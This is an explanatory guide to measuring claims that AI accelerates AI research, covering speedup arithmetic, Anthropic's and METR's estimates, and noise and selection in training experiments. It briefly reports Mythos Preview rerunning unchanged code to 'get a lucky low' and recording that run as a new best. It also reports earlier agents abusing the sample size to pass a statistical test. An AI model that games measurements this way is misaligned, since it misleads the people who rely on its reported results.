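# How to judge claims that AI is speeding up AI research

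## What a research speedup is and how one result becomes a forecast

AI companies use their AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and propose changes to model training. Estimates of how much faster this makes research are usually a single number, called a speedup, such as 2x or 4x. These numbers come from experiments, staff surveys and AI systems' reports on their own work, and two similar numbers often measure different things.

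In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two such numbers about one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff reported that the model made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model. Anthropic put the speedup in its overall progress below 2x. These figures don't conflict, because the staff were judging how much more work they got done and Anthropic was estimating how much faster its models improve. That improvement also depends on having the computing power to try ideas out at full scale.

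### Four quantities

A *task speedup* is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If an engineer needs ten hours to write a program alone and seven hours with an AI assistant, the task speedup is 10 ÷ 7, or about 1.43x.

An *efficiency gain* measures an improvement in code or a training method, not in a worker's productivity. It is the factor by which a change cuts the time or computing needed to reach a fixed result. If a model needs 100 hours on a chip to reach a certain test score, and a new training recipe gets it there in 80, the efficiency gain is 1.25x. Such gains can accumulate over several years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites OpenAI's finding that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

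A huge efficiency gain can represent a fairly ordinary amount of work. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. Anthropic equates a 200-fold gain on this test with eight hours of human work, and a 300-fold gain with forty hours. Mythos Preview's best result was 399-fold, which on this scale equals at least forty hours. That is impressive, but the figure measures how much faster the kernel ran, not how much faster research went.

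*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's useful output across all of their work, including meetings and thinking. Suppose coding fills 40% of a researcher's week, AI makes coding four times faster, and nothing else changes. The same work then takes 60% + 10% = 70% of a week, so a 4x speedup in coding gives an uplift of 1.43x. Even if coding took no time, the uplift would be only 1.67x.

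Taken strictly, then, an uplift of 4x is a very strong claim. On one reading, given in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it means that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour they work now, without burning out. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models help that much. The word "useful" in the definition matters too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold figure for lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

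The *progress multiplier* is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress, after accounting for computing power and other inputs. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on an ability index and now gain 16. If 2 of the 6 extra points come from buying more chips and 4 from AI's help with research, the progress multiplier is 1.4x, even though the models are improving 1.6 times as fast.

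### Arithmetic with ratios

Some studies report time saved and others report a speedup, and the two are easy to confuse. A task that takes 30% less time takes 70% of the original time, so the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43x. A speedup of 1.3x saves only 23% of the time.

| Time saved | Task speedup |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43x |
| 50% | 2x |
| 60% | 2.5x |
| 75% | 4x |
| 90% | 10x |

The speedup rises steeply towards the bottom of the table, so for large speedups, a modest misjudgement of the time saved causes a large error in the reported figure. Someone who saves 60% of their time but believes they save 75% will report a speedup of 4x instead of 2.5x.

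Researchers prefer to average ratios such as speedups with the *geometric mean*, because it treats "four times faster" and "four times slower" as equal and opposite. The geometric mean of two ratios is the square root of their product, the geometric mean of three is the cube root of their product, and so on. If AI makes one task four times faster and another four times slower, the speedups are 4 and 0.25. Their product is 1, whose square root is 1, so the gain and the loss cancel. The ordinary average is 2.125, which wrongly suggests that AI doubled the speed of work.

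Anthropic's 4x is a geometric mean of widely varying answers. It would be the same if all the staff had answered 4x or if half had answered 1x and half 16x. A geometric mean also doesn't measure how much time AI saves on a whole job. If AI makes a one-hour task ten times faster and doesn't speed up a nine-hour task, the geometric mean of the speedups is 3.2x, but the ten hours of work still take 9.1 hours, a speedup of 1.1x.

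### What depends on the numbers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic's models would reach it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if they brought about "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires it to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would otherwise expect. That rate must also be double the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Finally, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than hiring or extra computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend looks likely to bring further acceleration. Once the threshold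 is met, the company plans steps that include research on defending against the best-resourced attackers and outside review of its risk reports.

Doubling the pace of progress means making as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in an ordinary year, for a combined scale-up of 9x. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81x, so a year at double pace must also bring 81x. Because progress compounds, doubling the year's scale-up to 18x would make it only about 1.3 times as fast as normal (log 18 ÷ log 9). If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress but did not change the growth of computing power, the year would bring 3 × 9 = 27x, which is 1.5 times the normal pace.

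Anthropic judged in April that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, and reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might well be higher.

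METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November. The main public measurement uses an index that combines many tests into one score per model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

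A *confidence interval* is a range that researchers compute from their data, usually at the 95% level. This means that if a hundred teams each collected fresh data and computed a range the same way, about 95 of the ranges would contain the true value. METR's interval lies entirely above 1, which is good evidence that progress sped up. It also includes 2, so we can't tell from it whether the pace has doubled.

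The interval also excludes uncertainty about the method itself. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which, applied to the 1.9 figure, gives a progress multiplier of about 1.7x. But Anthropic's threshold requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial share of a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed it. The public figures place Anthropic close to the threshold but don't show which side it is on.

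Forecasters use speedup estimates too. Forethought's model of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, takes as inputs the rate at which AI software has become more efficient and the growth in research effort behind it. One of its sources is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that interval covers gains from 6-fold, if efficiency doubles every 14 months, to 147-fold, if it doubles every 5 months.

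### The chain from one result to a forecast

Many claims about faster research start with a single experiment. Suppose an AI system finds a change that lets a small language model train 1.5 times faster. Six conditions must hold before anyone can use that result to forecast the pace of AI progress, and a different error threatens each one. In the table, *baseline* means the method, person or period against which researchers measure a speedup.

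| What has to hold | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The gain is real | Random variation in the measurements, or a lucky run that someone picked out from many |
| It holds against a good baseline | The old method was badly tuned, so almost any change would have beaten it |
| It holds for larger models and other tasks | The change works only in the setting where the system found it |
| Similar gains will keep coming | The system has picked the low-hanging fruit, the improvements that were easy for it to find |
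| The gains raise a researcher's output | The task is a small part of the job, or people misjudge how much the AI helps |
| Higher output raises the pace of progress | Computing power runs short, or the pace rose for some other reason |

In an invented example, the 1.5x speedup falls to 1.3x in repeat runs, 1.15x against a well-tuned baseline, and 1.05x on a much larger model. That is still useful, but its long-term value depends on the gains that follow. A new 1.05x gain every month compounds to 1.8x in a year. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total never gets much past 1.1x. And if human researchers would have found the same changes just as soon, AI has not increased the pace of research.

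Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. One group of outside testers had too little time to let Mythos Preview run many experiments, so Anthropic treats their results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

Some evidence skips part of the chain. A staff survey starts from researchers' output, so it doesn't depend on whether any particular training trick was real. An index of model scores measures the pace of progress directly, but the cause is then hard to find. In April Anthropic found its models improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the timeline. It still concluded that AI had not doubled the pace, largely because it traced the gains to human research through interviews with the people involved. It could not publish the details, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

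Two of the errors come up with nearly every kind of evidence. One is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the cases people observe or report differ systematically from the rest. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. The claims were not a random sample of the model's work, since people talk about what impresses them. Anthropic acknowledges that its check also had a selection effect. Because it looked only at reported successes, it could find exaggerated ones but not those that everyone had overlooked.

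The *winner's curse* is the tendency of a result to overstate the true effect when someone chose it because it looked best. This can happen without any dishonesty, because every measurement contains some luck, and luck has usually inflated the best of many measurements.

A user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After it finished optimising, the model reran identical code about 160 times, writing in its reasoning, "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low." The program typically took about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. That run was roughly two standard deviations below the typical time (a standard deviation measures how widely results usually scatter). With ordinary bell-shaped scatter, three or four of 160 runs of unchanged code will be that fast by luck alone. The overstatement is only about 1.4% because the timings were steady,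 but recording the fastest run would be far more misleading with noisier measurements.

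## Noise and selection in a single efficiency result

Training a language model twice with identical code can give different results. Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, a program for training small models, and a public ranking of how quickly it can train one to match GPT-2, a model from 2019. To match GPT-2, a new model must score above 0.256525 on a combination of 22 tests. In March 2026, Karpathy ran one version of nanochat seven times with the same command. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the scores ranged from 0.25119 to 0.26765, and three were below the threshold. The average was 0.25714, just above the threshold, but it would have been below it without the best run.

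### Why identical runs differ

Training starts from random values set by a number called the *seed*. Changing the seed changes those values and often the order of the training text.

Two training runs with the same seed can still differ because of the hardware. The chips add up thousands of numbers at once and round as they go, so the last digits can change when the order of the additions varies. These differences grow during training.

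Data order can affect scores more than people expect. Karpathy found that loading nanochat's data files in a different order gave slightly better scores. The documents inside the files were already thoroughly shuffled, so the default order just happened to be an unlucky one.

Timings also depend on the machine. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a team of students beat a record of about 81.8 seconds. The old record program took 80.4 seconds on their development machine and 85.9 seconds on one they rented. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) attributes the difference mostly to hardware. The team's improvement saved about 0.6 seconds. If they had timed the old program on one machine and the new one on the other, the difference between the machines would have been much larger than the improvement they were trying to measure.

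### A confidence interval from paired runs

The remedy is to run the old and new versions in pairs several times, with the same machine, seed and data order within each pair. In this invented example, a researcher measures how many minutes each version takes to reach a fixed test score.

| Seed | Old version | New version | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 100.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
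| 3 | 100.9 | 98.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 101.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 100.0 | 98.4 | 1.6 |

The five savings have a standard deviation of 0.63 minutes. Dividing that by the square root of the number of pairs gives a *standard error*, the typical error of the average, of 0.28 minutes. For five pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, so it runs from 0.8 to 2.4 minutes. The new version is almost certainly faster, with an efficiency gain of about 1.016x.

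If the researcher had used ten unrelated seeds and got the same ten times, there would be no pairs to compare. The interval would run from −0.8 to 4.0 minutes, and the new version might well be slower. Pairing helps because a slow seed slows both versions, and subtracting one time from the other removes that shared effect. It helps less if the change is so large that the two versions respond differently to the same seed.

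More runs narrow the interval slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Halving it takes four times as many runs. Karpathy's seven scores give a 95% interval of 0.252 to 0.262, which includes the pass mark, so these runs aren't enough to establish that this version matches GPT-2 on average.

### The best of many attempts

A confidence interval computed this way is valid if the researcher picked the change before seeing any results, but not if the researcher tried many changes and reported the best one.

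Suppose someone tries 100 changes that have no effect and measures each with a standard error of 1%. The measured gains follow a bell curve centered on zero. Each has a 99.31% chance of being below 2.46%, so the chance that all 100 are is 0.9931^100, or almost exactly one half. The other half of the time, the best of the 100 changes appears to gain more than 2.46%. On average, the best one appears to gain 2.5%.

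This is an extreme case of the winner's curse, because the whole gain is luck. With 10 useless changes, the best appears to gain 1.5% on average, and with 1,000 it appears to gain 3.2%. A gain of 2.5% with a standard error of 1% seems convincing on its own, because a useless change would do that well only about once in 160 tries, but it is unsurprising as the best of the researcher's 100 tries.

Real searches include some changes that work, so the best result is usually part luck and part genuine gain. A calculation known as *shrinkage* estimates how much is genuine. It needs to know how much the true gains vary from one change to the next. Suppose they centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5%, while the measurement error is still 1%. The expected true gain is then

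observed gain × (true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance))

= 2.5% × (0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²)) = 2.5% × 0.2 = 0.5%.

Only a fifth of the variation between measured gains reflects real differences, so a fifth of the winner's lead is likely to be real. If the researcher measures each change four times, the error falls to 0.5% and both fractions rise to a half.

The formula needs no further correction for picking the best of 100, provided the assumed distribution of true gains is right. That assumption is the weak point, because most changes to a well-tuned program probably do harm. If the true gains centre on −0.5% instead of zero, the same observed gain of 2.5% implies an expected true gain of only 0.1%.

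Selection also happens when researchers report only results that pass a test of *statistical significance*. By convention, a result is significant if noise alone would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calculates how much such results exaggerate. One example is a study that found a 17-point difference in women's voting preferences between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of about 8 points. Voting intentions rarely move that much, so Gelman and Carlin supposed that the true difference was 2 points. A study that noisy would reach significance only about 6% of the time. Its significant results would exaggerate the effect nearly tenfold on average, and about a quarter of them would get the direction wrong.

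The same arithmetic applies to training tricks. If a change has a true gain of 0.5% and is measured once with a standard error of 1 percentage point, the result will be significant about 8% of the time. The significant estimates will average about 2.4% in size, nearly five times the true gain. A noisy test therefore misses most small improvements and overestimates the ones it detects.

### Seven hundred changes to nanochat

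In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a setup in which an AI agent edits the training code of a small model by itself. After each edit, the agent trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks its *validation loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text kept out of its training. The agent keeps the edit if the loss falls and undoes it otherwise. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes the agent running twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

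Karpathy left a version of this running for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped. Together they cut the time nanochat needs to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, as VentureBeat reported. That is an 11% reduction, or a 1.12x efficiency gain. The average gain per change is about 0.6%, which is small enough for noise to matter a great deal.

If all 700 changes had been useless, a test at the 5% level would still have passed about 35 of them. This problem is called *multiple testing*, and it means that an error rate that is tolerable for one test produces many false discoveries over hundreds. One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 700 tests and a measurement error of 1%, a change would have to show a gain of about 3.8% to pass, and hardly any real improvements to a well-tuned program are that large.

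So 20 successes out of 700 would prove nothing if a 5% test had picked them, but autoresearch keeps a change only if it beats the best score so far, and that bar rises with every lucky run. If the scores were pure luck, the first change would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 700 changes, luck alone would produce only about 6 successes. In another session, which Garry's List describes, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, compared with about 5 expected from luck. The agent was finding real improvements, though several of the changes it kept may still have been luck.

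At least one kind of edit was certainly noise. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, list changes of random seed among the autoresearch edits that "worked". They don't say which session these came from, so the 20 edits may not include one. Changing the seed only draws again from the same noise, so an agent that keeps the change has kept a lucky run, not a better method. Some gains from one session failed to reappear in the next, and Karpathy remarked, "These things are fragile."

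Karpathy then trained a larger model five times with the combined changes. The five runs averaged 0.2690, and the pass mark was 0.2565. If their scores varied about as much as those of the seven earlier runs, the average was more than five standard errors above the mark. This average is much better evidence than the search results, because it excludes the lucky runs that helped to select the changes.

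The five runs also used a different measure of success. The agent had compared hundreds of versions on the same validation text, so it could have picked changes that happened to suit that text. Repeating the training with new seeds would not reveal this. Karpathy acknowledged the risk, according to adlrocha. The 22 tests are a separate check, and the model passed them comfortably.

The 11% may be slightly too low, because the old version barely matched GPT-2 in 2.02 hours, while the new one clearly beat it in 1.80. Karpathy thought a slightly shorter run might also have passed, but held back because the margin on validation loss was thin. The five runs don't show which of the 20 changes matter, since they tested the changes only as a package. People also heard about this search because it succeeded. METR warns that reports of AI contributions to optimisation problems are "biased towards successes",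 which makes it hard to generalise from them.

### The speedrun's rules of evidence

The NanoGPT speedrun's rules include a statistical test. Entrants train a small model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its validation loss reaches 3.28, the level of Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. Because the loss varies between runs, the rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough runs to show at *p* < 0.01 that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. This means if the true average were exactly 3.28, results as good as the entrant's would turn up less than 1% of the time.

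The students, for example, tried a couple of dozen ideas for their entry, from new optimisers (the rules for adjusting the model after each step) to changes in the model's design. They first ran each idea once, which eliminated about a third of them. Most tests of the remaining ideas then used eight runs each. The winning idea, a small correction to the model's attention layers (the parts that relate each word to earlier ones), let them shorten training from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410.

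Cutting those 30 steps without the correction gave an average loss of 3.28316, which is above the limit. With the correction, ten runs averaged 3.27865 with a standard deviation of 0.00105. The standard error is 0.00033, so the average is about four standard errors below the limit, with a *p*-value of 0.0014. The time saved was 0.55 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.71. The efficiency gain is only 1.007x, but ten runs of each version on one machine were enough to measure it.

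djdumpling presents the 0.0014 as evidence that the new version has a lower loss than the old record. It fits the test against 3.28 instead. The difference in loss between the two versions has a *p*-value of about 0.2, so it could easily be luck. This doesn't hurt the entry, since the contest only asks for the same loss in less time.

The old record is less secure. The students ran it ten times and got an average loss of 3.27941, which is 1.3 standard errors below the limit and would not meet the contest's standard. They used different chips, so this isn't a formal failure. But entrants have an incentive to trim training until it only just passes, and an entry that only just passes probably had some luck.

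The rule also doesn't account for the attempts that led up to a submission, because it covers each submission separately. If people submitted 100 entries whose true average loss was exactly 3.28, about one would pass.

### Prime Intellect's study of 18 models

AI agents can make far more attempts than a few students. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect had two agents work on a track of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. With that many runs, a lenient test would have accepted many lucky results. The company credits Keller Jordan, who created the track, with an early reminder to check results against the noise and to prune. Late in the search, one agent removed parts of its best recipe one at a time and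 retuned the rest. This saved about 20 more steps, because some of the parts it had added were making the recipe worse.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* followed in August and reported 153 runs across 18 AI models. Each agent had eight H200 chips, no internet access and up to about eight days. It received a training script and had to reach a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible.

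To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with seeds it could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, not just below 3.28. Prime Intellect chose that margin so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. It fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had abused the sample size to pass the statistical test.

The starting recipe was an entry on the public leaderboard, which had accepted it at 3,250 steps. Under Prime Intellect's test, it needed 3,290. The 40-step difference is about 1.2% of the training run and matters most for the weakest results.

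| AI model | Best result (steps) | Gain against 3,290 | Gain against 3,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 1.21x | 1.19x |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 1.13x | 1.11x |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 1.12x | 1.11x |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 1.08x | 1.07x |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 1.02x | 1.005x |

GPT-5.5 saved 56 steps against the higher baseline and 16 against the lower one. The higher baseline is the fair one, because the agents' records had to pass the same strict test. The best human result, 2,600 steps, was a claim still awaiting acceptance. By Prime Intellect's measure, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and that claim. If the human recipe, like the baseline, needed 40 more steps under the stricter test, the figure would be 87%.

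The agents' performance was noisy too. Two runs of the same model with the same setup ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one. If results follow a bell curve, a typical gap of 54 steps implies that the best of three runs beats the average run by about 40. The scores in the table therefore overstate what a single attempt would usually achieve. They also don't reliably rank models that finished close together. After 24 hours, Fable 5's best run was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5's, well within the noise, whereas the weakest results were 230 steps behind Fable 5. Prime Intellect acknowledges the high variance and claims only that the results sort the models into tiers.

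Nearly all the agents found similar ideas, so much of the difference between them came from how well they handled noise. The noise estimate in the instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise for itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss, but much less than changing the seed does. Several models then compared recipes on a shared seed, which let them detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

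Weaker models often rejected an idea after one seed, or discarded gains that were too small to pass the test on their own. If a change has a true gain of 0.5% and the measurement error is 1%, a single test will make it look harmful about 31% of the time. The stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. They also retested old decisions. Opus 5, for example, retuned a setting under a newer recipe and set a new record.

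### Checks for a single result, and their cost

Anyone who reports an efficiency gain should decide before starting how many runs to make and when to stop. Suppose a researcher tests a useless change repeatedly, checks for significance after each batch of runs, and stops as soon as a result is significant. With five checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false success is about 14%, and with twenty it is about 25%. Prime Intellect fixes the number of runs at eight, which prevents this problem within a single claim. But an agent can still make many claims. If it submitted 100 recipes that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 10%.

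This is why the report should also count every attempt, including failures, crashes and abandoned ideas. An AI system that reruns identical code until it gets a fast time has made many attempts, even if it reports only one. Without the count, a reader can't tell whether a 2.5% gain was the first thing the researcher tried or the best of a hundred, and so can't work out how good the best result would look if none of the changes had helped.

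The surest check is a set of confirmation runs that weren't used to choose the winner. Their average is free of the winner's curse as long as the researcher reports it regardless of the result. Including the original winning run in the average would bring back some of the bias. If the search relied heavily on one validation text, the confirmation runs should use a different one.

Cost limits how often a developer can repeat a run. It can't train its largest model eight times to confirm a 1% gain. Even Prime Intellect, which worked with a small model, said it could not afford to repeat its multi-day agent runs many times.

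Repeat runs are practical for most of the search because the selection usually happens on small models. Testing all 700 of the agent's changes eight times each would take 5,600 runs. Testing each one once and giving the best 20 another eight runs takes 860, which is only 23% more than the search alone. Karpathy's confirmation added even less, with five 1.8-hour runs taking nine hours after a two-day search. Shared seeds reduce the compute needed further, and shrinkage needs no extra runs.

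How precisely a gain must be measured also depends on its size. If run-to-run error is about 1%, a developer doesn't need eight runs to tell whether training time has halved. The best of 1,000 useless changes would appear to gain only about 3%, so noise and selection can't explain a 1.5x efficiency gain measured that precisely, although a badly tuned baseline could. Noise and selection matter more when a developer combines many small gains. If it adopts 20 changes and overstates each one's gain by half a percentage point, the combined gain comes out about 10% too high.

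The objection still applies to the final, full-size training run. A developer that trains its largest model only once can use smaller models to estimate the noise, but it cannot directly check that the estimate holds at full size.

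## Whether small-scale gains survive better baselines and larger models

A gain that fresh runs reproduce can still be worth little to a company that trains large models, often because the old method was poorly tuned or because the gain shrinks as models grow.

The best-documented example of both involves optimizers, which adjust a model after each training step. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten proposed alternatives and the speedups their inventors claimed over AdamW, which were 2x for eight of them, 1.4x for one and 3x for another. A true 2x speedup would halve the computing needed for pretraining, the most expensive stage of building a language model. Yet with few exceptions, developers of large models had kept using AdamW.

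### Retuning the old optimizer

Researchers choose an optimizer's settings, or *hyperparameters*, before training starts. One of these is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). Several of the papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Wen and colleagues tried this recipe on a model with 100 million parameters and found that changing only the learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast. A new optimizer that is twice as fast as AdamW with the GPT-3 settings may therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

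Comparing two optimizers at the same settings can be unfair, because they may need different ones. The Lion optimizer, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

One badly chosen setting can more than double a new optimizer's apparent lead. With the best settings the team found, AdamW brought a 130-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.529, and Muon, one of the new optimizers, reached 3.464, a lead of 0.065. When the team doubled AdamW's batch size, its loss rose to 3.611. Against that baseline, Muon's lead would have been 0.147.

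A hidden flaw in the code can have the same effect. In tests of an optimizer called Sophia, its inventors did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made an unusually low learning rate look best for AdamW. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

They tuned AdamW and ten rivals in three phases. In the first, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, repeating this until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of training text. Most hyperparameters either hardly mattered or had the same best value at every size, so in the second phase they retuned only the others, in six more combinations. In the third, they extrapolated the best settings to a model with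 1.2 billion parameters, because a full search for every optimizer at that size would have taken too much compute. They ran a full search there only for AdamW, and the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one it found.

To convert losses into efficiency gains, they estimated how much text AdamW would need to match each rival. For example, Muon brought a 300-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.224 with 6 billion tokens (short pieces of text). AdamW reached 3.264 with 6 billion tokens and 3.166 with 12 billion, so it would have needed about 8 billion to match Muon. Muon's efficiency gain is 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.3x.

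The best new optimizers gained up to 1.4x at 130 million parameters, about 1.3x at 300 and 520 million, and only about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the lower loss didn't lead to better test results. Muon averaged 66.98% across ten benchmarks, and AdamW averaged 67.15%. These gains exclude the extra arithmetic that Muon and similar optimizers do at each step. A good implementation keeps that overhead below 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel a 1.1x gain.

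The team compared optimizers only at the end of training. The learning rate usually falls towards the end, and the optimizers' ranking can change as it does, so a lead halfway through may not last.

The 1.1x figure is uncertain. Doubling the training text from about 42 to 85 billion tokens lowered AdamW's loss on the 520-million-parameter model by 0.045. At that rate, a gain of 1.1x corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.006, twice the difference the team ignored when tuning. At 1.2 billion parameters, the full search covered only AdamW, so slightly poor settings for Muon could have hidden much of its gain.

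### Predicting the gain at ten times the size

Suppose a company wants to estimate the gain from these optimizers on a 12-billion-parameter model, ten times the size of the largest one in the study. The study found gains of 1.4x at 130 million parameters and 1.1x at 1.2 billion, and two simple curves pass through both points.

One assumes that the gain falls by a fixed amount each time the model grows tenfold. Between the two sizes, the model grew 9.2-fold and the gain fell by 0.3, which works out to 0.31 per tenfold increase:

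gain = 1.1 − 0.31 × log₁₀(size ÷ 1.2 billion)

The other assumes that the part of the gain above 1 shrinks by a fixed factor. It went from 0.4 to 0.1, which works out to a 4.2-fold reduction per tenfold increase:

gain = 1 + 0.1 ÷ 4.2^log₁₀(size ÷ 1.2 billion)

| Parameters | Measured gain | Fixed amount | Fixed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4x | 1.40x | 1.40x |
| 300 million | about 1.3x | 1.29x | 1.24x |
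| 520 million | about 1.3x | 1.21x | 1.17x |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1x | 1.10x | 1.10x |
| 12 billion | not measured | 0.79x | 1.02x |

The two curves differ by at most about 0.05 within the measured range, but they diverge by 12 billion parameters. If training with AdamW took 100 days at that size, one curve predicts that the new optimizer would take 98 days and the other predicts 127. The fixed-amount curve fits the middle sizes slightly better, but this is weak evidence for it because the gains are rounded and come from only four sizes.

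Wen and colleagues extrapolated with a more elaborate method, fitting a formula for each optimizer's loss based on model size and amount of text. They predicted that Muon would do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, with a loss of about 2.573 compared to 2.571. The 0.002 difference is smaller than the formulas' typical errors on the runs used to fit them (0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW), so the prediction is very weak evidence that Muon stops helping.

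Formulas of this kind are fragile. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted the usual one,

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five numbers come from the fit. They then left out one training run at a time and refitted. For AdamW, the estimates of A had a standard deviation of 4,612 around a value of 4,966. A change in one fitted number can make up for a change in another, so very different formulas match the same small models almost equally well.

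To fix this, they fitted the formula to AdamW and let every other optimizer only multiply the effective model size and the effective amount of text. This more than halved the error when they used models below 1 billion parameters to predict the loss at 1.5 billion. But a constant multiplier implies that the gain stays about the same at every size, which is the point in dispute. The multiplier also varied by setting. Relative to AdamW, Muon multiplied the effective amount of text by 2.08 in one family of models and by 1.41 in another family trained on different text.

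### Muon in larger models

The Muon optimizer is the main counterexample to the idea that gains from small experiments fade. Keller Jordan and collaborators published it in 2024, after using it to set records in the NanoGPT speedrun. Muon evens out the update to a whole matrix of parameters so that a few directions don't dominate it, whereas AdamW scales the update to each parameter separately.

Muon needed some changes before it worked well in large models. As *MuonAll* (2025) recounts, researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates. They then used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens. The company later used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. This shows that Muon can train a very large model, but measuring its gain over AdamW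 would require a second run of the same size with AdamW.

Direct comparisons do exist at intermediate sizes. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active at a time. Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW and kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. Large batches let a company spread training over more chips, so this advantage matters most for the biggest models. SOAP also had to be modified, because its standard version was unstable with large batches.

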